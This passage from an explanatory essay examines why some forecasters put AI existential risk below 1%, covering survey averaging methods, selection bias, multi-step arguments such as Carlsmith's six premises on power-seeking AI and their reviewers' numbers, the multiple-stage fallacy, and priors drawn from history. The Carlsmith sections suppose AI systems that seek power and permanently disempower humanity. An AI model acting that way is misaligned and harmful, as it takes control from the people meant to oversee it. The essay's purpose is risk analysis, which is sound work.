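The tournament also asked superforecasters how much their estimates depended on the arrival of AGI. On that question, their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI or transformative AI existed by 2070. If their estimates were low mainly because they were uncertain about its arrival, this assumption should have raised them far more. The institute later ran an adversarial collaboration, a structured debate between sceptics and people worried about AI. Similarly, the sceptics gave a median of 0.1% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, but 90% for AI that outperforms humans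 in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by then.

Estimates below 1% for AGI still make sense for a near deadline, such as the end of next month, but over several decades they are now hard to reconcile with what most of the panel expects.

According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report, the same panel's "catastrophe" question in late spring 2026 was about AI causing the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population. The answers should therefore be compared with the tournament's 2.13% estimate for catastrophe, not its 0.38% estimate for extinction.

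### Why the choice of average matters

Surveys usually summarize hundreds of answers with one number, and the usual ways of calculating that number treat small probabilities very differently. Suppose that five people estimate the same risk at one in a million, 1 in 10,000, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is about 12%, and it would barely change if the two lowest estimates were zero. The median is 1%, no matter how far below 1% those two estimates are. The geometric mean is about 0.2%, because very small estimates lower it much more than they lower the mean.

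The median is the middle answer, 1%. The mean is the sum divided by five, which is 12.2%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability to odds, which here are about 0.000001, 0.0001, 0.0101, 0.111 and 1. Multiplying these and taking the fifth root gives odds of 0.00257, or a probability of 0.26%. The group estimate from the same five opinions can therefore be well above 1%, exactly 1% or well below it, depending on the method.

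The table shows what happens when one person changes their answer.

| Change | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 12.2% | 0.26% |
| Lowest answer becomes one in a billion | 1% | 12.2% | 0.065% |
| Lowest answer becomes zero | 1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Highest answer becomes 90% | 1% | 20.2% | 0.40% |

Changing one respondent's estimate from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes the mean, because both numbers add practically nothing to the sum. The geometric mean does change, because dividing an estimate by 1,000 has the same proportional effect however small the estimate is, but a single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are.

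The best average depends on why people disagree. If one of the five has the right model of the world and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is the natural choice, since each person has a one in five chance of being right. If all five are estimating the same quantity and tend to be too high or too low by some factor, the geometric mean makes more sense. It also fits the way evidence multiplies odds in Bayes's rule. Both descriptions are partly true of AI risk, so any single average loses some information.

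The choice of average also matters with real answers. Grilo left out the zeros and found a median yearly risk of AI extinction of 0.0129%, a mean of 0.12% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.0055%. The mean is 22 times the geometric mean. Leaving out the zeros is probably the best option if the people who gave them meant "tiny", but it removes the seven lowest answers and so raises the geometric mean, which would have been zero if he had kept them.

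The gap between the median and the mean in the 2023 survey has a similar cause. Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%, and the upper half contributed the rest. Even if a quarter of the sample had answered below 1%, changing all of those answers to one in a million would have lowered the mean by less than a quarter of a point. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes a mean of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from the prediction platform Metaculus in March 2026, with about 3 points of it from AI. Neither mean reveals much about how many respondents think the risk is negligible.

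### Who answers, and who doesn't

No method of averaging can correct for people who never took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey of researchers. The wording differed slightly from the survey's and two years had passed, but people who attend such an event are also likely to be unusually worried about AI risk.

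The tournament had a milder form of the same problem. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who think the subject is silly had little reason to sign up, and even less to stay for months of discussion. All of this would push the experts' median estimate up.

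Other kinds of selection could push estimates down. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolve within about two years, for which predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is often right. That habit may make them less accurate on a question about an unprecedented technology. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Some of them might raise their estimates if they read the arguments, though they may have read little because the basic idea struck them as implausible.

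AI Impacts sent invitations for the December 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It used 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. These researchers know more about unreleased systems than most academics do. Their careers, and often their shares, also depend on the technology, and some joined the companies because they were worried about it. It is therefore hard to say whether their underrepresentation raises or lowers the survey's estimates.

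A low response rate could distort a survey's measure of how common estimates below 1% are. Suppose 20% of respondents are sceptics. If sceptics were half as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 33% of the people invited, and if they were twice as likely, they would make up 11%.

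## Reaching a small number by multiplying the steps of an argument

Most people who answer surveys about AI risk don't show how they got their numbers. Several sceptics have published their working, however, and it often has the same form. They list the steps that must all occur for the outcome to happen, give each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have occurred, and multiply. With three steps, the rule is:

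P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and a 40% chance that the organizers will cancel a match if it rains. The chance that rain stops the match is then 20%. The product falls quickly as steps are added. If each of ten steps has a 60% chance given the steps before it, no single step looks unlikely, but their joint probability is about 0.6%.

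Researchers disagree about whether people who use the multiplication rule choose the right steps, and whether they can estimate the probabilities well enough, but nobody in the debate disputes the rule itself.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used the method to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. They wrote the essay for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The contest's judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Both men worked in AI, Sanders at OpenAI and Allyn-Feuer at the drug company GSK, and they wrote that AGI was likely to come eventually and might threaten humanity's existence.

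Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's low estimate depends on a strict definition of AGI. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems in large-scale use by 2043, at less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker, and called this "transformative AGI". Neither driverless vehicles that replaced every human driver nor language models that read and write as well as people would meet the definition on their own.

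| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Firms invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
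| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest probability, 16% for running costs, comes from a comparison with the human brain. The authors estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second, and that the hardware of 2023 was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient. They expect hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years, so AGI would have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's computation to close the remaining gap. They are 80% confident that AGI will need an amount of computation within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. A bell curve with that spread gives roughly a 17% chance that a thousandth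 or less will be enough, which is close to their 16%.

The probability for this step therefore depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation. If the brain performed 1,000 times fewer calculations than the authors think, AGI could use as much computation as a brain and still meet the price. The same bell curve would then give 50% for this step, and the total would rise to about 1.2%. Their estimate may be too high, because artificial networks could already match people on a range of perceptual tasks with far less computation than it implies.

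Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argue that theirs is fair. The ten steps would need a geometric mean of about 79% to give a total of 10%, and 93% to give a total of 50%. In replies to critics, Sanders added that the product is small because he and Allyn-Feuer are uncertain about the steps. He thinks that expecting transformative AGI by 2043 requires much more confidence about the future than he has.

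This is a good reply if all ten steps are necessary. Most of them probably are for transformative AGI as the paper defines it. They may not all be necessary for the risks people worry about, because a system could be dangerous while it was still expensive to run and had no robot body. Multiplying only the paper's probabilities for the two software steps and the five derailment steps gives 9%. This figure is rough, because those probabilities assume that the other steps also occurred, but it shows how much the paper's estimate depends on its definition of transformative AGI.

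Progress in AI since 2023 mainly affects the first three steps. The median answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2026 imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel defined AGI by its performance in mainly non-physical occupations, so the answers are relevant to the algorithms but much less so to robots, chip production or cost. Evidence about the software alone could still lift the total above 1%, since it would be 1.7% if both software steps were certain. If the running costs were also certain to fall far enough, it would be 10%. Removing all five derailment steps would raise the total only to 1.1%.

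Neither author seems to have published a revised total. But Sanders told critics that estimates above 60% for the algorithms were completely reasonable and that he was open to a higher figure for learning speed.

### Six steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the method to catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they understand what gaining power over humans would allow them to do. He gave probabilities to six premises about the period to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

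1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total (65%).
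5. This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises yields about 5%. He called this estimate unstable and said it moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises gave products from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

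Open Philanthropy asked other people to review a draft. Carlsmith (2021) lists twelve reviewers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, including two he added in 2022 and 2023. The columns in this table correspond to the six premises, and a dash means the reviewer gave no separate number.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
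| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
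| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | 95% (4 to 6 together) | >77% |

Four of the twelve estimates are below 1%. That share is weak evidence of how common such estimates are, because Open Philanthropy chose some of the reviewers for their known disagreements with the report, in both directions. The table is more useful for seeing where a low total comes from.

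Garfinkel and Thorstad are both sceptics by this measure, but for different reasons. Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, gave no premise a probability below 15%. He expected powerful systems to take longer to arrive than Carlsmith did, and he thought it plausible that developers would find it easy to select for AI that doesn't seek power. His total is low because he was moderately doubtful about several premises. Raising each of his six probabilities by a quarter, for example from 30% to 37.5%, would be enough to bring the total to 1.5%.

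Thorstad, a philosopher, gave four of the six premises probabilities of 20% or more, and their product is 4.4%. He gave 0.1% to the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build and 0.5% to the premise that the damage will grow into permanent disempowerment, which together reduce his estimate by a factor of 200,000. Replacing each of these two numbers with Carlsmith's 40% would raise the estimate to 0.7%, which is 32,000 times higher. Thorstad would still be a sceptic, partly because he gave only 20% to the premise about strong incentives.

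Changing Thorstad's mind therefore requires arguing about those two premises. His review asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find power useful. *What power seeking theorems do not show* also criticizes this idea. He was also sceptical that humanity would lose power permanently.

The last premise can decide who counts as a sceptic. Aschenbrenner, who has since come to expect advanced AI much sooner, gave disempowerment only a 50% chance of being a catastrophe, because he thought that AI systems' values would probably be only subtly wrong and might even be better than ours. His estimate is below 1% on Carlsmith's definition of an existential catastrophe, but 1.04% if the last premise is dropped and any permanent loss of human control counts.

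### The multi-stage fallacy

Garfinkel later wrote that his total had surprised him a little. He would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent, and he was sympathetic to the idea that using so many premises had biased the answer downwards.

Yudkowsky had already described this problem as the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. With a 50% chance at each of the remaining two, his chance of winning would have been 25%, but on prediction markets it was about 75%.

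*Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article on the argument, points out that a low estimate in 2015 may still have been reasonable. Silver more likely misjudged the later stages. If Trump had already passed four stages, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances of passing the remaining two should have been much better than 50%.

Estimating each step is difficult because people have to imagine being surprised by the earlier ones, and then work out what else they would believe. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the first, AI is hard to control and institutions respond badly, and each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of occurring. In the second, things are easier and each step has a 10% chance. Averaged over both worlds, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%. But the probability that all six occur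 is 27%, because there is a 50% chance of being in the first world, where they all occur 53% of the time.

The multiplication rule works here if the forecaster uses the right conditional probabilities. The first step has a 50% chance. If it occurs, the harder world becomes 90% likely, so the second step has an 82% chance. Given the steps before them, the third has an 89% chance and the rest about 90%. But few people would raise an estimate from 50% to 82% after merely imagining one step, particularly if they had read about the dangers of overconfidence. The same problem arises when several estimates depend on one uncertain assumption. For example, a forecaster who is unsure how competent governments are can't treat that uncertainty as new at every step.

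Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to choose probabilities near 50%, so an argument with n steps will give an answer near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format. Soares's own off-the-cuff probabilities gave 69% for the six premises and 77% for a version with three, and he suspected that he had still not corrected enough for this effect.

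Carlsmith anticipated some of this. In an appendix to his report, he compressed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is some evidence that his answer didn't depend on the number of steps, but it isn't very strong, since he already knew what the longer version implied.

One reply to the charge of fallacy is that using many steps is not a mistake in itself. Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's calculation about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, as an egregious example. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before calling it a fallacy. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament that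 produced the first superforecasters, recalled that top forecasters there used the method all the time. Neither one person's memory nor a single failed forecast about Trump is much evidence of how well the method works.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims really do require many things to go a certain way. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it makes sense to multiply the probabilities. Doing this well requires finding the steps an argument really has. If a common cause would make several steps likely, the forecaster should make that cause a premise. Carlsmith agreed that a fast increase in AI capabilities or general incompetence in the human response might be such a cause. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives, so he thought reasonable people could be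 uncertain about them separately.

Conditioning on earlier steps can also lower the later probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a world on the way to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. But they think it would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war, because a country might attack a rival that was about to gain an overwhelming advantage. They took this risk into account when they estimated a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war.

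The best available check on the size of the bias comes from superforecasters. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their forecasts, which the company Good Judgment collected. The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Their median probability that all six were true was 1%, about five times as high.

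Some of this gap may not come from the fallacy, since a product of medians can differ from the median of people's products. Suppose three forecasters estimate two steps at 90% and 50%, 50% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 50%, which gives a product of 25%, but the forecasters' own products are 45%, 45% and 1%, with a median of 45%. So the fivefold gap may exaggerate the bias. Even if all of it were bias, correcting by the same factor would raise Garfinkel's estimate only from 0.4% to 2%, and Thorstad's to 0.0001%, or one in a million. A tendency to choose moderate probabilities can't explain probabilities as low as 0.1% and 0.5%.

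The superforecasters' estimate also depends on how "existential catastrophe" is defined. They gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment by AI would be one, which is partly a question about ethics. Without that step, the product of their medians rises from 0.2% to 0.5%. In a separate set of questions, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, conditional on AGI by 2070. The later deadline may explain a lot of the difference, but a sceptic who cites the 0.2% should probably mention the 6% too.

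### Other routes, and the steps to survival

A catastrophe could happen even if one of the listed premises were false. Carlsmith says his total is therefore a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. In his exchange with Soares, he said he didn't think these cases accounted for close to half of the risk.

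The missing routes matter to a sceptic's estimate if they carry a lot of risk compared with the listed one. They would have to account for about 60% of the total risk to raise Garfinkel's 0.4% to 1%. Carlsmith's report also leaves out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people, so a low probability for his six premises isn't an estimate of the risk from all AI catastrophes.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which someone lists many ways something could happen and small overestimates of their probabilities accumulate. Suppose someone thinks of ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance because 5% sounds modest. The chance that at least one occurs is then about 40%. If the right figure for each was 0.1%, the total should have been about 1%.

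Carlsmith's argument needs six things to go wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them goes right. Soares thinks this is backwards and that survival needs several things to go right. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%), and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Restating Carlsmith's premises in positive terms does not answer Soares's objection, because humanity would still survive if any one of them went well.

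Lifland, a forecaster, made a similar point in his review. Players of a strategy game often aim for a position from which they are likely to win, and the equivalent for AI would be a situation in which nobody is going to build and deploy a system that disempowers humanity. When readers ask whether a particular system will cause a disaster, they may forget how many developers have to avoid one. If 20 developers each have a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, and their chances are independent, the chance that all of them avoid it is 36%. In practice their chances would not be independent, since a good safety technique or a strict law would help many developers at once. Treating them as independent would repeat Silver's mistake, but would make the estimated risk too high instead of too low.

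Carlsmith thought that aiming for a near-ideal future, as Lifland suggested, would bring in too many problems beyond the scope of his report. He also doubted that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. For example, a research community that wasn't especially competent might still solve an easy problem. If humanity certainly survives when all three conditions hold, and has a 50% chance when at least one fails, its overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 61%. To get the risk of catastrophe below 1%, someone who accepts Soares's three probabilities would have to think humanity survives more than 98.7% of the time when at least one condition fails. A sceptic may well believe that, but the disagreement is then about how much can go wrong before humanity is in danger.

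### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Even a careful calculation can rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, this is the probability of the disaster if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability of X is:

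P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

They suppose a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Multiplying these gives an overall probability of about one in a million, roughly 1,000 times the report's figure. The writer Scott Alexander has made the same point by distinguishing the confidence someone has inside an argument from the confidence they should have after considering that the argument may be wrong.

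A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. These figures come from published science, and most of the errors wouldn't reverse a conclusion, so they can't be used as an error rate for forecasts about AI. But forecasts about a technology that doesn't exist yet are unlikely to be more reliable.

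Ord and colleagues also distinguish three ways an argument can fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Anyone can check the multiplication in the AI examples, so the first two are the main concern. Thorstad's estimate could fail because AI systems acquire goals in a way he doesn't expect, which would be a problem with the theory, or because the six premises leave out an important route, which would be a problem with the model. If the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, and the model has a 90% chance of applying an adequate theory correctly, the argument has a 14.5% chance of being unsound even with perfect arithmetic.

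Suppose a sceptic is more confident than that, and thinks there is only a 2% chance that their model is wrong. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% when the model is wrong, the overall risk can't be lower than 2% × 5% = 0.1%, whatever the model's estimate. This minimum hardly matters for an estimate already close to it. Garfinkel's 0.4% would become 0.5%, but Thorstad's 0.00002% would become 0.1%, about 5,000 times higher.

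The table gives the floor for other assumptions.

| Chance that the model is wrong | Risk in that case: 0.1% | Risk in that case: 5% | Risk in that case: 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 0.002% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% |

Most of these values are below 1%, so the possibility of model error usually isn't enough to rule out being a sceptic. But every value is at least one in a million. To go below that, a person has to be extremely confident in their model, or think that the risk would be tiny even if the model were wrong.

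Model error could matter more for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate. The contest's judges, who didn't use the ten-step framework, gave probabilities between about 10% and 45%. If there is a 10% chance that the framework is badly wrong, and the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 would be 20% in that case, the overall probability rises from 0.4% to 2.4%. That would contradict their essay's title but still be well below the judges' range.

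Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a mistake in an argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than estimated, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise by far more than it can fall. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. Suppose that Yampolskiy's argument for 99.99% has a 2% chance of being wrong, and that humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving in that case. Humanity's overall chance of survival would then be at least 1%, which is 100 times the 0.01% implied by his estimate.

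A tiny probability can be reasonable even if the model behind it might be wrong. Someone who buys one of 10 million lottery tickets should give it about a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. They could be wrong about how the lottery works, but most such mistakes wouldn't make their ticket more likely to win than anyone else's. When there are very many mutually exclusive possibilities, most of them must have very low probabilities, because the total can't be more than 1. A sceptic can argue that a particular story about AI taking over the world deserves a very low probability for the same reason. This argument is more convincing for a detailed scenario than for the broad claim that AI will cause some kind of existential catastrophe.

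Independent arguments for a low risk can also lower the floor. If a sceptic has two, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04%. If the risk is 5% when both are wrong, the floor falls from 0.1% with one argument to 0.002% with two. This calculation doesn't apply to two arguments that both assume AI systems will never seek power, because both would fail if that assumption were false.

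An extreme example from physics shows how much a calculated risk can differ from the risk after allowing for errors in the calculation. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. A calculation might well give that answer, but even if there were only a one in a billion chance that it contained a serious error, and a one in a billion chance of disaster in that case, the overall probability would be 10⁻¹⁸, more than 10²² times higher.

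The sceptic's best reply is to question the 5% in the example. If it comes from Carlsmith's original estimate, anyone who uses it is assuming that they should fall back on the estimate of someone who is worried about AI. A catastrophe doesn't become 5% likely just because one's reasons for doubting it are wrong. A sceptic might instead fall back on how rarely new technologies have caused disasters on this scale, and choose 0.01%. With a 2% chance that the model is wrong, the overall risk would then be at least 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000, which is still ten times Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%. For his estimate to allow for a 2% chance that his model is wrong, the risk if it is wrong would have to be no more than 1 in 100,000.

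## Starting low because of history and the burden of proof

Instead of breaking the case for AI risk into steps, a sceptic can start with a low prior, before looking at AI in any detail, and leave others to produce the evidence that would raise it. Sceptics defend such a prior by pointing to the historical record, by arguing that this century is unlikely to be the one that decides humanity's future, or by arguing that nobody has properly made the case for AI risk.

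### The historical record

The argument from history is that no technology has caused human extinction, most predictions of technological doom have failed, and the world usually changes slowly. If AI resembles earlier technologies, the probability that it ends humanity should therefore start out very low.

Laplace's rule of succession turns the first observation into a probability. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule assumes that each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. If an event has not happened in any of n trials, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains the 2 as two imaginary extra trials,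 one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't.

*Homo sapiens* has survived about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a 1 in 2,002 chance, or 0.05%, of extinction from any cause in the next century. Counting technologies instead of centuries can give a much higher estimate. If 20 earlier technologies transformed society as much as AI might, and none caused extinction, the rule gives 1 in 22, or 4.5%, for the next one.

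| Reference class | Cases so far without extinction | Laplace's answer for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries of *Homo sapiens* | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Notable inventions | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Technologies that transformed society | 20 | 4.5% |
| Technologies that might be able to kill nearly everyone | 2 | 25% |

The counts in the last three rows are illustrative, and the two cases in the bottom row are nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. The answers differ by a factor of 500. This is the reference class problem. AI belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the mathematics doesn't determine which class is right. Some of the trials also aren't over, since nuclear weapons could still cause a catastrophe.

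The 4.5% is also suspicious because Laplace's rule starts by giving the first technology a 50% chance of wiping out humanity, which nobody believes. Davidson's more flexible version lets the user choose the starting point. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 and then sees 20 harmless technologies ends up at 1 in 1,020, which is almost the same. A sceptic who gives AI a 0.1% chance of causing extinction "because no technology ever has" is therefore relying mostly on the estimate they started with.

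The opposing reference class is species that met a more capable one. *Homo sapiens* once shared the planet with at least four other kinds of human, all now extinct: Neanderthals, Denisovans and two small-bodied species on islands in Southeast Asia. When an event has happened in all n trials, Laplace's rule puts the probability that it happens in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 5 in 6, or 83%.

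This class has problems too. It has only four cases, and researchers disagree about how much our ancestors contributed to each disappearance. Most mammal species have so far survived human dominance, and rats and dogs have benefited from it. Neanderthals also had no say in what *Homo sapiens* wanted, whereas people design and train AI systems. Whether AI belongs with ploughs or with rival species depends on whether advanced systems will behave like tools or like agents with their own goals. That question is a large part of the two sides' disagreement, so choosing a reference class can't settle the dispute.

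Humanity's survival so far may also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody can look back on their own species' extinction. Whether the risk per century had been 0.001% or 1%, anyone alive to check would find that humanity had survived. On the strictest view, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1 and our survival is no evidence of safety. Not everyone accepts this. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, at a risk of 1% per century, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, so its survival is reason to suspect that the risk was lower.

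Other species' extinctions, which we can observe, help us estimate our own risk. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, puts the typical lifespan of a mammal species at around half a million years, which implies an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 5,000 per century. This is good evidence that natural risks are low, but it has little bearing on AI, which did not exist for almost all of that time.

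The record of failed predictions has the same limitation, because no one would be left to record that a prediction of human extinction had come true. Predictions of smaller disasters can be checked. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, lists nuclear power, genetically modified crops, trains and the bicycle among the technologies whose dangers people exaggerated. He calls these examples anecdotes and would like someone to study how often people overreact and how often they underreact. Asbestos and leaded petrol would count as cases of underreaction.

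Even a terrible record of false alarms does not by itself justify putting the probability of disaster below the base rate. Suppose people raise the alarm about every new technology, dangerous or not. The alarm is then worthless as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of disaster stays at the base rate. It would fall below the base rate only if people were less likely to raise the alarm about dangerous technologies than about safe ones.

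The observation that the world changes slowly fits the last two centuries better than the whole of history. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over 200 years, while AI that automated scientific research might raise that to 100% or more. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, agrees that this is a reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036, but notes that the economy grew more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. Extrapolating the long-run acceleration with one model gives growth above 30% a year by some point between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky gives this projection little weight, because the model fits the industrial revolution poorly and researchers disagree about whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few jumps.

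Steady growth can't last forever either. MacAskill calculates that after 10,000 years of even 2% annual growth, the economy would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Today's rate could give way to stagnation as easily as to explosive growth.

### Is this century too special?

MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, is also the main source of the argument that our time is unlikely to be uniquely important. He measures how influential people are by how much good they could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly, instead of investing them for later. His argument then runs as follows:

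1. If civilization survives and spreads to other planets, an astronomical number of people will live after us.
2. Before looking at the evidence, you should treat yourself as a random member of everyone who will ever live.
3. Your prior for being among the million most influential people ever is therefore a million divided by the total.
4. The evidence that we are among them is not strong enough to overcome such a low prior.

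With 100 trillion people to come, a low figure by MacAskill's standards, the prior is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would require a likelihood ratio of about 10 million, and he doubts that informal arguments about future technology can provide anything close. In his 2019 version, he used a higher prior of 1 in 100,000 for the claim that this is the most influential century. After considering the arguments for it, he put his credence between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt "very made-up and very unstable".

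He also thinks the claim is fishy, which is different from being improbable. Any order of cards dealt from a shuffled deck is extremely improbable, but if the cards come out in perfect sequence, probably nobody shuffled them. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the most important moment in history should suspect their reasoning. People find their own time vivid, and many have thought it decisive. MacAskill quotes Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, who called the chance to unify the country "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

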